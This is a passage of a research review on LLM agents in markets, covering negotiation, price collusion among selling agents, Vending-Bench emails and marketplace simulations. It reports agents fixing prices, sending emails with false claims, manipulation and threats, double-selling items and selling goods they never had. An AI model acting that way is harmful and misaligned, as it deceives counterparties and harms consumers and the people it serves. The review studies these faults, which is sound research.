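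Reasoning appears to help agents refuse bad deals. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents in negotiations among more than two parties accepted less than their outside option. The rate for GPT-5.4-Mini was 14.7 percent with reasoning and 67.8 percent without it. For Grok-4.1-Fast, the rates were zero and 45.9 percent. Operators that limit reasoning to save money could therefore also weaken their agents' ability to refuse.

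Newer models can still try to accept deals that are worse than no deal. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8.9 percent of cases when it knew nothing about the other side's reservation price, but never when it knew the exact figure. This is odd, because an agent needs only its own reservation price to recognise a loss.

Some agents have the opposite problem and fail to walk away. Zhu and colleagues' weaker buying agents, especially Qwen2.5-7B, often kept asking for a discount until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest price. These negotiations ended without a deal even though the agent hadn't decided to refuse.

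Older models also tended to make generous offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a three-player trading game. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and language models up to 62 percent. People proposed fairer trades, which other players rejected more often, while GPT-4o agents offered larger concessions and accepted most offers they received.

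A concerted refusal requires agents to give up gains as well as avoid losses. In the example with 100 buyers, each agent must turn down a $10 product worth $12 to its principal. Agents seem willing to reject a small gain while they can still bargain. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1, for an equal split. When both agents knew the reservation prices, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92.

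With no turns left, an agent whose only goal is to gain from the current deal should accept any gain. GPT-5.1 buying agents accepted deals that gave them an average of 2.7 percent of the surplus, which would be about $4 in the rental example. An agent meant to hold out therefore needs a mandate to refuse even a profitable deal.

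## Experiments on coordination among agents

A buying agent and a selling agent negotiating over a car have opposing goals. The selling agents of five rental companies share an interest in keeping prices high, because all five companies earn more if none of them cuts its price. Researchers have tested many times whether selling agents can keep prices high together, but have done far less work on whether buying agents can push them down together.

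### Why a price cut may not pay

In the earlier example of five rental companies, half of the 100 travellers compare prices, and each company earns $1,500 in the one-round benchmark. If all five charge $400 instead, each serves 20 customers at a profit of $150 each and earns $3,000. One company could then drop its price to $399, keep its 10 random visitors, win all 50 travellers who compare prices, and earn almost $9,000. If the companies met only once, this incentive to undercut would make the $400 price collapse.

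When companies set prices every week, a price cut can also reduce their later profits. Suppose the other four would answer any cut by returning to benchmark pricing for good. The cut still earns about $6,000 extra this week, but it costs $1,500 in every later week. If a dollar of profit next week is worth δ dollars today (δ is the discount factor), the later losses are worth $1,500 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so the cut doesn't pay if δ is above 0.8. With only two companies, a cut wins fewer customers and a price war costs each company more, so the threshold falls to 0.5.

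Retaliation also depends on what the companies can see and remember. If rivals notice only half of all price cuts, the expected loss halves and the threshold rises to 0.89. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of rule for two sellers, in which both must be patient enough and each needs more patience when its rival has worse data.

Under these conditions a high price can last, but agents may not find one, since charging the benchmark price every week is also stable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built the market that many later experiments use to test whether agents reach high prices. In their experiment, two Q-learning programs did so without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that researchers still argue about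 such results, because programs that try too few alternatives can also get stuck at high prices without any threat of retaliation.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and gave them a record of recent prices and their own short notes. The agents soon charged more than the benchmark, partly because of concern about price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, so operators that tune their wording for profit may unintentionally make collusion more likely. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of tuning made high prices steadier, including in markets not used for the tuning.

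### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model that anyone can download. Each unit costs a seller $1. Shoppers follow the same kind of logit formula as in the mock-shop study, with a score of (2 − *p*)/0.25 for a seller that charges *p* and 0 for buying nothing. The agents don't know this formula, but they see their own results and their rivals' prices from up to 100 past rounds. The prompt also gives them a discount factor.

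Each test had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 rounds. Two patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of $1.80, 22 percent above the benchmark of $1.47. Two sellers that considered only the current round settled at the benchmark.

Keppo and colleagues also compare the larger markets with the two-seller benchmark of $1.47, but the true benchmark falls with each extra seller. This table shows the benchmark recalculated from the demand formula. The cartel price is the price that would maximize the sellers' joint profit.

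| Patient sellers | Benchmark | Cartel price | Price reached | Above benchmark | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% | Never |

Three sellers reached the full cartel price. Five never settled, but their lowest price in the final round was still about 15 percent above the correct benchmark, not the 3 percent that Keppo and colleagues report. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less stable but did not bring the price all the way down to the benchmark. The five sellers probably struggled to find a price that all of them would keep to. They didn't lack patience, since a discount factor of about 0.62 would be enough to hold the cartel price in this market if they retaliated as the rental companies do.

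Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. When a patient seller faced one that cared only about the current round, prices averaged $1.62. When both sellers were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was $1.58. In one such run, the uninformed seller stayed at $1.60 while the other settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a price. The program kept jumping between prices, and the language model stopped trying to hold a steady price. The lowest final price was 2 percent above the benchmark when the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above it when the program was still learning. The 8 percent figure is no lower than the 7 percent for the pair with unequal data, so mixing algorithms disrupted stability more clearly than it lowered prices. Pairing the model with a smaller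 version of itself made little difference, since the two settled at $1.78, although they took 458 rounds to do so.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each, and concluded that the same pattern held. Prices did follow the pattern, averaging $2.31 with two patient sellers and $2.00 with one patient and one impatient seller. But $2.31 is so far above the cartel price that it drives many customers away. If both sellers charged $2.31, each would earn about $0.24 per potential customer, compared with $0.22 at the benchmark and $0.34 in a cartel. If both charged $2.00, each would earn about $0.33. In this case, the difference in patience lowered the price but brought the sellers closer to a perfect cartel's profit.

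### Models from different companies

Lee placed four sellers in a market and varied which company's model each seller used. The models were cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. All agents had the same instructions and saw the last 20 rounds. Lee tested four markets with a single model, six with two models running two sellers each, and one with all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

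The table shows eight of the 11 markets. The cartel gain is the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn over the benchmark. A market counts as settled if its prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds. With four sellers, the benchmark price is $1.33 and the cartel price is $2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the cartel gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | $2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
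| Claude only | $1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | $1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | $2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| All four | $1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets captured 31 percent of the cartel gain on average and single-model markets 40 percent, but the difference was not significant. Markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than the average of the single-model markets for the same two models, and those with Claude but not Gemini tended to be less collusive. Most of these individual effects are too uncertain to rely on after correction for the number of tests. The clearest reduction was in the market with all four models.

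The GPT sellers' results show why profit alone is a poor measure of collusion. These sellers earned less than the benchmark profit because they usually charged too much, not because they competed. Their prices drifted throughout the 200 rounds, and consumers were slightly worse off than they would have been under a cartel. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep a mixed market from settling in at least 17 of 20 runs.

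Retaliation seems to explain little of the pricing in the markets that settled. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, before seeing any rival's price. They adjusted their prices over the next 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent.

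In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at $3.00. Each earned less than half of the benchmark profit, yet the sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. It looks more like they made correlated choices and then kept the same price out of inertia. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies correlated choice in a theoretical model of two sellers that rely on the same language model. The language model has a built-in leaning towards high prices, which retraining can change over time.

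Sellers that don't retaliate let a rival profit from their high prices. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged an average of $1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. The DeepSeek sellers earned 87 percent of the cartel gain and the Gemini sellers 59 percent. A seller whose agent keeps its price high may therefore gain less than a rival that charges a few cents less.

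Keppo and colleagues mostly varied what the agents wanted or could see, while Lee kept both the same and varied the company behind the model. This difference may explain why they seem to disagree about whether variety breaks collusion. In both studies, a participant whose prices kept moving could stop a market from settling, whether it was a Q-learning program or a GPT seller. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs with different models colluded about as much as pairs with the same model.

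Other differences in design make the numbers hard to compare. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model, mostly with two sellers, and stopped each run once prices had settled. Lee let the runs continue because a pilot had shown that some markets changed course later. Rental companies that buy pricing tools from different suppliers would probably all tell the tools to seek profit, and the tools would see the same public prices, so Lee's test is closer to their situation. Its results give little reason to expect that a choice of suppliers will protect customers.

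### One company that prices by hand

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves that when agents are keeping a price high, a single seller can bring it down by going back to pricing by hand. In the model, the seller with the lowest price gets every customer, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The person who takes over pricing follows a no-regret strategy, which over time earns at least about as much as any one fixed price would have.

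If the seller that switches was earning no more than the median profit, the average price in a market of *N* sellers falls to at most about (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, which is 0.52 with five sellers and 0.33 with ten. The proof compares what the seller can earn before and after the switch. A typical seller among ten earns only a small share of the original profit, and it can't earn more by switching because the original arrangement was stable. But a no-regret seller always captures a sizeable share of whatever profit the market still yields, so that total profit must be small.

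If several sellers switch, the upper limit on the price depends on how many switch, and it holds whatever strategies the other agents use. That limit is about 0.41 if three switch and about 0.09 if five do. However, the result for a single seller assumes that the remaining agents keep the strategies they chose when every seller used an agent. If they can adapt to the particular seller that switched, the price may stay high however many sellers there are. Giving every customer to the cheapest seller also makes undercutting far more powerful than in Lee's market, where a DeepSeek seller could price below Gemini for most of a run without starting a price war.

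### When sellers can send messages

In all of these experiments, sellers could communicate only through their prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers can also write to one another. Five buying agents and five selling agents traded metal in lots for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the trade price halfway between them.

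The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers, and ten without messages. All agents ran on GPT-4.1. When they could send messages, the sellers coordinated more in their private reasoning and their asking prices became more alike.

| | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can talk | $90.52 ($88.06 to $92.87) | $451 ($381 to $521) |
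| Sellers cannot talk | $87.71 ($86.18 to $89.69) | $613 ($385 to $919) |

Sellers that talked to one another got a higher price per lot but made less money. Dividing their total profit by their average profit per trade suggests that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 80 for sellers that didn't talk. Buyers paid more per lot and bought fewer. The intervals overlap, so the ten sessions don't establish that talking lowered profit. They do show that agents can collude in their messages without profiting from it, at least while they are learning how much buyers will accept.

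In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 per trade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers averaged $88.63. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers averaged $89.37 and had the highest total profit, although these intervals overlap too. As in Lee's experiment, mixing models did not reliably reduce sellers' earnings.

Agents can also propose price fixing when nothing in their instructions suggests it. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents (usually four) each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices and can email one another. Each starts with $500 and tries to finish with the highest profit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 2,583 emails between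 agents in 20 simulations, which involved 13 models in total.

In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, to "keep margins healthy for everyone." Claude wrote that it had already been discussing prices with two other operators, and it offered to share supplier contacts. Accepting a proposal like this would be explicit collusion.

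Li and colleagues used a language model to label each email and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they involved false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. About 21 percent of the misaligned emails involved collusion, which is roughly 70 emails, or between three and four per simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were unusual in that explicit proposals to collude made up much of their misaligned email. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from another agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, although the study can't show that the first email caused the second.

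These figures count the emails agents wrote, including any the recipient ignored, and do not measure the prices customers paid. Twelve models also ran the business without competitors. Nine of them earned less when they had competitors, and average profit was $1,447, compared with $3,076 without competitors. Any agreements the agents made by email did not restore the profits they made when they ran the only machines. The count of misaligned emails may also be too low, because in a check of 50 emails, the first stage of labelling found only 57 percent of those a researcher had marked as misaligned.

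### Could buying agents break up a cartel?

Buying agents that compare more prices do not necessarily weaken collusion, because they increase both a seller's gain from undercutting and its loss in the price war that follows. In the rental example, if all 100 travellers compare prices instead of half of them, a company that undercuts the $400 price earns about $15,000 instead of $9,000. But the price war then leaves it with no profit instead of $1,500 a week. The two changes cancel out, so although more comparison lowers the benchmark in this example, the companies can still hold the $400 price if their discount factor is above 0.8.

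Buying agents could do more to weaken a cartel by making discounts harder for rivals to see. A company that gives a traveller's agent a private quote of $350 risks less retaliation than one that posts $350 on its website. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers had unequal data, which fits this idea. A comparison service that publishes every quote might instead help companies watch one another. I expect the choice between private and public quotes to affect a cartel more than the number of sites each agent checks, but no experiment described here varies whether quotes are private.

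The most direct evidence that a buying agent can disrupt collusion is Calzolari's simulation, in which one agent exaggerated its demand to tempt two sellers to undercut each other. That agent controlled all demand, so the result applies to a single dominant operator, not many independent agents.

Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* describes simulations in which a platform's goal for its recommendations also changed the prices that sellers' pricing algorithms reached. The simulations included several kinds of recommendation system and used Expedia hotel-booking data to set the model's parameters. A recommendation system isn't a buying agent, but the operator of a buying agent must similarly choose what the agent should prioritize. An agent with predictable weaknesses can even make things worse, as in Affonso's simulation, where a platform and its sellers learned to exploit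 those weaknesses.

### How to test a joint refusal

None of the experiments cited here tests whether several buying agents can refuse a seller's terms together. The double auction software could let buyers message each other, but the reported experiments changed conditions only for sellers. The Vending-Bench agents were buyers when they ordered stock, but Li and colleagues classed pooled orders that met a supplier's minimum as neutral, so the published rates do not show how often the agents pooled orders.

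A simple first experiment would repeat the double auction but let only the buyers message one another, to test whether they form a bidding ring, a group that agrees to keep bids low. If the ring lowered the price from $90 to $84, each buyer's gain per lot would rise from $10 to $16. The buyers would gain more in total only if they kept more than 62.5 percent of their trades. Researchers would therefore need to record the number of trades as well as prices, since sellers that talked appear to have lost almost half of their trades.

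A refusal needs its own design, because the agents must turn down a price that would benefit their principals. The earlier example with 100 buyers, who each value the product at $12, can shrink to 12 buyers. Eight of them must then refuse $10 to make the $6 price just as profitable. At first the seller should be a simple program that cuts the price whenever at least eight agents refuse, so that any difference between groups comes from the buyers. Each group would play 50 rounds under one of these conditions:

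- The agents know nothing about one another.
- After each round, they learn how many agents refused.
- They can exchange messages before they decide.
- They can sign a pledge that binds them only if at least eight sign.
- One operator instructs all of them to refuse $10.

Each condition would need to be tested with groups of agents that run on one model and groups that mix several. It would also need to be tested with two sets of instructions, one to get the most from each purchase and another that also allows the agent to reject a good deal to seek a better price later. Without the second set, agents that failed to refuse might only have been following their instructions.

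The groups without contact are essential because eight of the 12 agents can refuse by coincidence. If each agent independently refuses half the time, at least eight will refuse in 19 percent of rounds. If each refuses 30 percent of the time, that falls to about 1 percent. Copies of one model could all refuse far more often than these estimates, which assume independent choices, much as every Gemini seller opened at $3.00. Messages or pledges matter only if groups of the same model refuse successfully more often with them than without them.

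The next step would be to replace the simple program with a selling agent that can wait or offer one of the refusing agents a private price, such as $9. If agents accept that price as readily in the group as they do alone, the group will probably break up.

Success should mean a higher average gain for the principals, not just a lower price. A group that gets the $6 price in half of the rounds and buys nothing in the other half gains an average of $3 per member per round, only $1 more than if everyone had paid $10 in every round. Because the agents in a group influence one another, 20 groups of 12 would count as 20 observations, not 240.

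## Simulations of whole markets

By simulating a whole market, researchers can study how buying agents search for sellers, how sellers reprice once agents are common, which sellers survive, and what happens to people who have no agent. Researchers decide which buyer meets which seller in a bargaining experiment, but in a market an agent has to find sellers itself, and its purchases can change the prices other people face.

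Some mistakes also appear only when an agent deals with several others at once. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that bought and sold for 30 days. They then copied each market and had the model under test control 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. The total rose to 107 when the instructions added sales targets and deadlines. A two-party test would have missed this, because each conversation could look reasonable on its own.

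### Searching among 300 businesses

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or contractors.

All the agents connect to one server, where they can register, list the actions the market allows, and carry out an action. The five actions are searching for businesses, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying for a proposal and collecting new messages. Buying agents search and pay, and selling agents make the proposals. Because agents look up the list of actions, researchers can add new ones, such as refunds, without rebuilding the agents.

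A customer's gain from an order is *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is what a suitable order is worth to her, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the dishes she wants. *F* is 1 if she gets every dish and amenity she asked for, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price. If her dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 leaves her $22 better off. The same order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wanted leaves her $18 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers, so it leaves out what the businesses earn.

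When Bansal and colleagues gave each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to search for themselves, but the leading companies' models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. In a later talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal attributed the drop to agents contacting too few businesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list, and contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. The agents also tended to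 accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this offer is more likely to be bad when the list is longer, because a longer list contains more poor matches.

This first-proposal bias was the strongest effect in the study. Agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 agents choosing a contractor, which accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices, whereas the mock-shop experiments found a strong position bias.

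A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but the way sellers would respond is a larger risk. If every agent took the first acceptable offer, a restaurant could win customers by answering faster but not by charging less. Prices could then rise as they did in the earlier rental example, where travellers chose a company at random and all paid $400. The simulation could not test this, because its sellers did not learn from one order to the next.

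All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models, including the newer GPT-5.4, choose between New York hotels. Only five picked the first-listed hotel almost regardless of what it offered, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. But Kireyev showed the hotels together on one page. An agent can compare two hotels on a page and still fail to wait for a second restaurant to reply, so this study doesn't show whether current models still have the bias that Bansal and colleagues found.

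### When sellers can go bankrupt

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a year in a market where five selling agents offer the same product. Sellers can change their prices every day, and those that run out of money are removed. Each seller starts with $500, pays $1 per unit of stock and has overheads of $2 a day. About 30 customers arrive daily, and each checks the prices of a few randomly chosen sellers and buys from the cheapest.

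When customers checked three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt across three runs, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4. The firms kept undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. The survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. The firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a price of $1.94, and none went bankrupt.

Checking more prices made bankruptcies more common. The demand rule explains much of this. If the five firms charge different prices, 30 customers divide among them as follows:

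| Firms each customer checks | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every buyer checks all five firms' prices, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing and still pays its overheads. Karten and colleagues instructed firms to price above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When buyers checked three prices and all five firms had this instruction, it cut the bankruptcy rate to 7 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. When buyers checked all five prices, more than 65 percent of firms still went bankrupt with every model.

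Karten and colleagues treat survival as a sign of a healthy market, but economists who study collusion might judge the same prices differently. When every customer compares several identical products, the competitive benchmark is the unit cost of $1. A firm that charges $1 can't pay its overheads. If the five firms split the customers equally, each must charge at least $1.33 to cover its costs, so all five can survive only by charging more than the benchmark. By this report's definition, the Claude firms were colluding tacitly when they charged $1.94.

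The crashes are also consistent with the experiments in which selling agents kept prices high. Most of those experiments used a demand formula in which a slightly more expensive seller loses only some of its customers, and no seller could go bankrupt. Real shops probably fall somewhere in between, since they can fail but new ones can also open, which *Agent Bazaar* does not allow. A surviving seller charging three and a half times its costs would normally attract competitors.

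### Two hundred renters, half of them with agents

Huang and Xiao designed their car rental market to compare customers who have buying agents with customers who don't, which neither of the other two simulations does. It has six rental companies and 200 renters, 40 of whom rent in each period. Language models play the renters, their buying agents and the companies. Half of the renters receive an agent, and 20 of the others, the bystanders, never get one.

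Each renter has errands that need a car and pays $120 for taxis if she fails to book a rental. The companies charge about $70 a day, $10 below their cost, and rely on two fees to make up the difference. The first is a refuelling fee of up to $15, which applies unless the renter fills the tank before returning the car, a task her agent cannot do for her. The second, of up to $12, is for a pre-ticked extra that she can cancel online before a deadline. An agent with an advisory mandate explains the terms and sends reminders, and one with an executing mandate can also cancel the extra once she approves.

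The companies don't know who has an agent. They can change their rates and fees, move the fees to an appendix or make cancellation harder. A pricing tool recommends a rate and fees. A company must keep its rate within 10 percent of the recommended rate, but it can ignore the recommended fees.

Huang and Xiao ran each of 30 markets for eight periods without agents, saved it, and then continued it for 24 more periods in several versions. The versions differed in whether agents were introduced and whether the companies could adapt their terms. Every version had the same renters facing the same days, so differences between versions mostly reflect the agents and the companies' response to them. The main results come from the last eight periods.

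When companies could not adapt, agents with an executing mandate saved their users $13.7 per renter per day. When companies could adapt, the saving was $8.7, of which $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 from bookings that renters would otherwise have failed to complete. Without agents, these renters ended nearly 15 percent of their days with no car because they ran out of free hours before finishing a booking. Companies can raise a rate to recover a lost fee, but they have no reason to stop an agent from completing a booking, so the saving from completed bookings seems more likely to last.

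Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao made a forecast by measuring how the model renters and agents behaved, then simulating the market with fixed rules in place of language models.

| Executing mandate, per renter-day unless stated | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' saving on the first day | $13.8 | $13.3 |
| Users' saving in the last eight periods | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the headline daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
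| Share of lost fee revenue the companies recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Bystanders' extra cost | $3.6 | $0.4 |

Renters without agents paid only $0.4 more in total when other customers avoided fees, with a 95 percent interval from $0.6 less to $1.3 more. Under the cross-subsidy argument, these bystanders should pay more. Their daily rate did rise by $4.4, but the companies also cut their fees. The share of their rentals on which they paid for the extra fell by 30 percentage points. At the $12 maximum, that would save them an average of $3.60 per rental, most of what the higher rate cost them.

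A reliable estimate required many markets. In the first ten, bystanders paid $1.7 more, with a margin of error of $1.6. In the next 20, they paid $0.3 less, with a margin of $1.1. If Huang and Xiao had stopped after ten markets, they would have reported a small but statistically significant increase in what bystanders paid.

The agents in these markets also did something close to refusing together. Each agent cancelled the extra only to help its own user, but about a fifth of the time the companies responded by charging no fees to anyone. That almost never happened without agents. Agents that make similar choices can therefore change a contract term even if none of them is trying to. But the user loses nothing when her agent cancels an unwanted extra, so this is a much easier test than turning down a car she would be glad to have.

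### Why the sellers decided who paid

Huang and Xiao compared seven versions of the market to find out when bystanders lose, ranking them by how much bystanders paid in fees without agents. In two versions at the high end, with fees of $12.7 and $14.6 a day, bystanders lost $3.6 in one and $5.6 in the other when agents arrived. In three versions with fees of about $2 to $6, they saved between $2.6 and $4.7. A company that earns little from fees has little to recover when customers start to avoid them. Most of these estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect; only the $3.6 loss and the $4.7 saving are clear.

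Bystanders' losses also depended on how companies set their fees. The main simulation had the same $12.7 in fee income at stake as the rule-based forecast, but its bystanders lost almost nothing. The companies in the forecast always priced strategically, whereas the language models in the simulation followed the tool's advice on fees only about a quarter of the time and passed on much less of the lost revenue.

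Huang and Xiao also replaced only the model that ran the companies. With the new model, the companies mostly followed the pricing tool. They charged no fees 87 percent of the time, never obstructed a cancellation and barely changed their rates. Because the renters and their agents were unchanged, the difference in the companies' behavior must have come from the new model.

In a further test on six markets, Huang and Xiao announced that the pricing tool would set the fees. The tool bases its recommendations on how many customers actually pay each fee, so it stops recommending a fee that agents regularly cancel. The companies did not resist and proposed the tool's fees 99 percent of the time.

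| Average over all 24 periods | Companies set fees | Tool sets fees |
|---|---|---|
| Periods without fees, once agents arrived | 19% | 89% |
| Spending by future users, without agents | $101.3 | $99.8 |
| Spending by the same renters, with agents | $90.9 | $94.7 |
| Saving from having an agent | $10.4 | $5.1 |

An agent was worth half as much when the tool set the fees. Of the $5.3 drop in value, $1.5 came from renters without agents paying less and $3.8 from renters with agents paying more, presumably because avoidable fees had been folded into the rate. The bystanders seemed to gain about $2.3, but the margin of error was $4.3. In the last eight periods alone, the drop in the agents' value was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Abolishing hidden fees may therefore be fairer to people without agents but also make agents less useful.

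### Models in the role of people

A simulation in which a language model plays a selling agent tests software that a shop could use, but when the model plays a renter, the result depends on how closely it behaves like a person.

Huang and Xiao's simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5 percent of days, whereas field tracking of real shoppers found that between 0.1 and 1 percent opened a licence agreement. The models failed a screening test that Huang and Xiao had set in advance, and the study went ahead under a fallback rule. The renters still cancelled the extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. An agent raised this to 97 percent with an executing mandate and 93 percent with an advisory one. People might well ignore a reminder that these renters followed, so the gap between the two mandates could be much larger for real renters.

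Renters who read the terms also give companies a reason to behave well. On average, 5.6 of the six companies held a badge for listing their fees openly and keeping cancellation easy, and renters treated the badge as worth about $6.5. In the version where rule-based renters who did not read the terms replaced the language models, bystanders lost $5.6 and half of the companies obstructed cancellation. When a company obstructed cancellation by accepting it only by phone, agents cancelled in time on just 13 percent of rentals. The reassuring result for bystanders may therefore hold only where customers read the terms far more than people do.

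Simulated customers are also too reluctant to walk away. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model a conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. The model closely matched customers who went on to buy. But among customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not fix the problem. A simulated market made up of such customers would make refusals look rarer than they are.

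The rules of a simulation can also distort its results. In *BazaarBench*, agents told to exploit other traders earned $33 a week, mostly by selling things they never had, compared with $20 under ordinary instructions. Buyers often completed these purchases even after inspecting the item. When Wang and colleagues instead assumed that an inspection would reveal the problem and the buyer would refuse, the instructions to exploit others raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

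Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found a similar problem in their own simulation of hotel bookings. They tested two platform rules, one against asking about a guest's budget and one against forcing extras into a package. The rules seemed to raise welfare by 87, 35 and 29 units with three sizes of the same model. But only sellers under the rules had used an offer form that let buyers choose extras one by one. Once every seller used that form, the rules changed welfare by 7, −14 and 24 units.

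Even models that trade only for themselves can depart from what economists expect of a market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which human traders soon approached the competitive price. In their version, the competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2. GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing a deal. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, achieving 91 percent of the possible gains by the last round. A price that differs from the competitive one is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless researchers know that the same agents can reach the competitive price when they have no reason to collude.

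Market rules that help human customers may also do little for agents. In Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 played both customers and experts. Only the experts knew whether a customer needed a large treatment, which cost them 6 to provide, or a small one, which cost 2. If experts must charge for the treatment they actually give, prices of 7 and 3 should reassure customers, because the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. The simulated customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the expert's profit on each treatment. Over 16 rounds, the rule worked no better than having no rule.

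## Tests of permissions, instructions and market rules

Agents in simulated markets have shown many faults, from double-selling to fixing prices by email. To address them, a marketplace or an operator can change the market's rules, the agents' instructions or what agents may do without asking. Researchers have tested or modelled several such changes, but an improvement in a test can come from something other than the rule being tested.

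### When a rule only seems to work

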